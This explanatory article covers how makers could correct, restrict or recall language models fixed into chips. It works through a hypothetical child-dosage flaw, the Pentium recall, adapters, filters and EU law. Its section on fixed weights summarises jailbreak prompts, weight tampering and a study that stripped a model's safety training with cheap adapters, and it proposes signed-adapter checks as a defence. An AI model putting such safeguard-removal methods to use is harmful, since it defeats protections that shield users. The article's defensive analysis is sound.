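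## Correcting or withdrawing a model that cannot be rewritten

Suppose a manufacturer sells 50,000 fixed-model chips containing the same model, then learns that the model sometimes recommends an adult dose of a painkiller when a parent asks what to give a small child. The manufacturer can trace all of the chips through sales records. Of these, 30,000 are on cards in data centres, and 20,000 are in appliances with no network connection, like the clinic's box. The manufacturer can't change the base weights in any of them.

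A company that hosts a model on its own GPUs could correct it much more easily than a chip manufacturer could. It would replace one file, and every user would get the corrected model within minutes. A developer that has published its model's weights is worse off than the chip manufacturer, because it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or find out who has the old file.

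### Corrections that leave the chip in place

The quickest correction is a filter, a program that checks questions or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Data centres could install it the same day, but someone would have to visit each appliance, or its owner would have to be willing to load the update by hand.

Filters can work perfectly when a flaw is exactly defined. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes divided numbers incorrectly because five entries were missing from a table in its circuit. MathWorks' *The Pentium Papers* (2016) describes a workaround of less than a dozen lines of software. It checked each divisor for risky patterns of digits and, if it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing:

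(15/16 × a) ÷ (15/16 × b) = a ÷ b

The answer stays the same, but the chip no longer needs the missing entries.

Nobody could write such a list of risky patterns for the painkiller flaw, because parents might misspell the drug, ask in another language, or mention the child's age three messages earlier. If the 50,000 chips answer 500 million questions a day and one in a million triggers the flaw, they give 500 dangerous answers a day. A filter that catches 95 percent of them still lets 25 through. If the filter also blocks one harmless answer in a thousand, it blocks 500,000 a day, and some operators will switch it off.

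Sending suspicious questions to another model would be better than blocking them. SiliconANGLE reports that AMD wants Taalas's chips to work next to its Instinct GPUs in the same racks. A GPU in such a rack could answer medical questions with a corrected model, and a false alarm would then only make the answer somewhat slower. The clinic's box has no GPU that could do this.

The operator can also add a standing instruction, such as never to state a dose for a child. The model can apply this to wordings that nobody foresaw, but it may fail to follow it, especially if the user insists. Instructions work better for stopping the model from doing something than for giving it the right answer. The operator could include a table of correct doses, but this would take up context memory, which is probably scarce on a chip like the HC1.

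An adapter can change the model's behaviour more thoroughly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter covering every layer contains about 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes at 16 bits each. The manufacturer would train it on a GPU, using examples of correct answers and a copy of the chip's rounded weights. This is a good reason to keep that copy, despite the risk of a leak.

Because the adapter affects every answer, it could introduce new errors, so the manufacturer would have to test the whole system again. The flaw would also return if the server restarted without reloading the adapter. Nobody appears to have published a test of a corrective adapter on an HC1.

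Intel adopted a similar arrangement after the Pentium. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that the Pentium's microcode (the built-in steps for carrying out its instructions) was in ROM, so nobody could change it. The Pentium Pro of 1995 still had its microcode in ROM but added a small SRAM for up to 60 replacement steps, which the computer loads each time it starts. Intel wanted the SRAM for testing, then realised that it could also be used to fix faults in chips already sold. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2024 Intel used a microcode update to address excess voltage that was destroying its Raptor Lake processors, and replaced only the damaged ones.

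Li suggests keeping 30 to 40 percent of the weights in SRAM so that more of the model can be changed. For a model with seven billion 4-bit weights, that would take 50 to 67 billion transistors, at six transistors per bit. The whole HC1 has 53 billion, so this looks impractical on a single chip.

### Restricting, disabling and replacing the chips

If no correction is good enough, the manufacturer can try to have the chips used only for tasks unlikely to raise the questions they get wrong. When some early 386 processors sometimes multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly, Intel sold them with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY". A data centre could move its flawed cards from health advice to sorting support tickets. A label would help less with a talking toy, since a child can ask it anything.

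Disabling the chips stops the flawed model completely, but owners also lose its useful functions. Most built-in off-switches exist only as designs, so the manufacturer would have to ask owners to unplug their cards. That request is reasonable for a website that can switch to a GPU, but a clinic that relies on its card may need a replacement first.

A replacement requires a re-spin. Liu and colleagues estimate that 160 masks cost $37 million, or about $230,000 each, so the two that change on an HC1 might cost just under half a million dollars. The wafers would cost far more. At $15,000 per wafer and 44 working chips on each, 50,000 chips would cost about $17 million before packaging, cards and delivery. If fitting a card takes 15 minutes, which is a guess, fitting 30,000 would take 7,500 hours.

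Making new chips may still cost little compared with training the model. Paresh Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. But even on Taalas's figures, new cards would take two months to arrive. The manufacturer would need filters or an adapter in the meantime, and it would have to test the new model before ordering the masks.

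### What happened when Intel recalled the Pentium

In a recall, the manufacturer asks owners to return their chips, and many don't. In 1994 Intel found a division error in its Pentium chip but considered it trivial, since it affected only about one in 9 billion random divisions. After the mathematician Thomas Nicely found the error independently and the press reported it, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. In December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and about a week later Intel agreed to replace any flawed chip on request. Intel set aside $475 million for replacements and write-offs, according to its 1994 annual report.

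Few owners accepted the offer. *Computers* (Hill, 1995), a Wall Street Journal article from the following April, estimates that owners had 5.5 million flawed machines. About 25 percent of companies asked for a new chip, often because they had staff to handle the exchange, compared with 1 to 3 percent of consumers. Requests totaled about half a million chips, enough for less than 10 percent of the flawed machines.

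At similar rates, the manufacturer in the example would get back about 7,500 of its 30,000 data-centre cards and 400 of its 20,000 appliances if their owners behaved like consumers, leaving more than 42,000 flawed chips in use. Owners would probably take a danger to children more seriously than a rare rounding error, but the manufacturer should still expect to have to chase them, which it can't do without good sales records.

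About half of Intel's charge, or roughly $160 per chip, was for 1.5 million flawed chips that it hadn't sold. A manufacturer of fixed-model chips could reduce this risk by storing half-finished wafers without the weights, because a flaw in one model wouldn't affect them. Such a flaw wouldn't reduce the value of unsold GPUs either, since a buyer can load a different model.

### Flaws that phones keep for life

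In 2019 a researcher released checkm8, a method of taking control of an iPhone through the code that runs when it starts. Apple couldn't fix the flaw in phones already sold because this code is in read-only memory inside the processor, according to CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about security flaws. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X.

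Apple didn't recall them. The attack requires having the phone in hand, which makes it much less dangerous than one that works over the internet. Trail of Bits noted in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) that shops were still selling the affected iPhone 8, and urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a model with a newer chip. The manufacturer in the painkiller example could set similar priorities, replacing the chips in clinics before those that sort support tickets.

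The newer iPhones also had a permanent flaw, though a different one. In 2026 researchers published an exploit called usbliter8. Sims's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* says it affects the A12 and A13 chips, so someone who followed the 2019 advice and bought an iPhone XS or 11 still has a phone that Apple can't fully fix. Researchers also found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Xbox One console, though it was much harder to exploit. Replacing a chip removes the known flaw, but the new chip may have others that can't be corrected either.

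### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Everyone could agree that the Pentium was wrong because division has one right answer, but language models make mistakes routinely. Llama 3.1 8B got about one in six school maths problems wrong in the tests by Pape and colleagues, and nobody would recall a chip for that. A manufacturer should therefore decide before the sale which mistakes, and how many of them, would make it replace the chips, rather than decide when it is facing the cost of a recall.

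People can disagree about how much a flaw matters even when it is exactly defined. Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter the Pentium error once in 27,000 years, while IBM said it could happen every 24 days. The estimates differ mainly because the companies made different assumptions about the numbers people divide. *Intel's $475 million error* criticizes IBM's assumptions as contrived and notes that IBM was selling a rival processor. Estimating how often parents will trigger the painkiller flaw would be even harder, because it depends on how they phrase their questions.

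A finished chip's model can't be rewritten, so *AI baked into silicon* argues that thorough safety testing has to come before manufacture. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 3 million independent, realistic questions, the manufacturer can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of dangerous answers is below one in a million. An HC1 could produce all the answers in ten hours at 200 tokens each, so the manufacturer could also repeat the test on the first finished chips before selling the rest.

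The hard parts are predicting what people will ask and checking 3 million answers. Another model could do most of the checking, but it would make mistakes too. Li recommends fixed-model chips for stable products that need a new model only every one or two years, such as medical diagnosis. The energy savings may suit such products, but two years is a long time to leave a dangerous medical error in use, so these products would need especially thorough tests.

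### What fixed weights protect against

Fixed weights also have a safety advantage, because nobody can retrain or replace the base model after testing. On a GPU server, an intruder could swap the model file for one with a hidden flaw, and a later owner could retrain the model to remove its refusals. A regulator that has approved a fixed model can be confident that every genuine chip made with the same masks still contains it.

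Fixed weights protect against tampering only once the masks are finished. If someone tampers with the weights before then, every chip is permanently affected. Fixed weights also don't stop users from getting around the model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts. A prompt that works on one chip will probably work on all 50,000 until their owners install a filter, which some owners will never do.

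Adapters are the main gap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish trained adapters to remove the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, on one GPU for less than $200. The 70-billion-weight version then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests, and its general abilities were largely unchanged. They used rounded base weights, so the rounding on an HC1 probably wouldn't prevent a similar attack.

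*AI baked into silicon* suggests that someone would have to hack the chip's memory to do this, which is harder than retraining a model from a file. That may be true of a locked consumer device, but Bajic presents adapters as a normal feature of the HC1. Anyone who controls the server could train an adapter on Meta's public weights and load it onto the card.

A manufacturer could leave out the adapter memory, but then it couldn't use an adapter to correct the painkiller flaw. A better option is to make the chip accept only adapters with the manufacturer's signature. The chip itself should check the signature, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a check in its software. The chip could also block all output until it has loaded a signed corrective adapter. But an owner who wanted to use their own adapter would need the manufacturer's approval, and might buy a GPU instead.

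### Duties to update and recall in the EU

Several EU laws would apply to the 50,000 chips, depending on when the manufacturer sold them and what they are used for:

| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | Companies must act on dangerous consumer products, with a recall if necessary |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
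| Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products, including software |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must handle security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | Providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |

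The AI Act's dates are later than the original ones because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network or another device, except some that have their own rules, such as medical devices. It is about security, so it probably wouldn't cover the painkiller error, which can happen without an attacker. It would more likely cover a flaw that lets someone use a prompt to extract patients' notes from the clinic's box. Under the act, manufacturers are expected to fix such flaws with free security updates. For a fixed-model chip, the update could be a filter or an adapter, but it is unclear whether a regulator would accept one that works only most of the time. A chip that can't load either would be hard to sell under this law, unless the device around it could provide the protection.

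The Product Liability Directive doesn't require manufacturers to update their products. They can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was the lack of a safety update within their control. This exception matters more for models that can be updated. The painkiller error was already in the chip when the manufacturer sold it, so being unable to change the weights is no defence. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered the error with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to believe when a test with a few million questions could have revealed it.

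It is less certain that bad advice makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed dangerous advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive still excludes mere information but expressly includes AI systems, so courts will have to decide how to treat an AI system whose only fault is the information it gives. The 50,000 chips already on the market fall under the old directive.

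For the talking toy, the product safety regulation matters most, and it already applies. The manufacturer would have to contact every buyer it can identify and publish a recall notice for the rest. It would normally have to let buyers choose between at least two of the following remedies, which are repair, replacement and refund. Repairing a toy with a fixed-model chip would mean fitting a new chip, so most owners would probably get a new toy or their money back.
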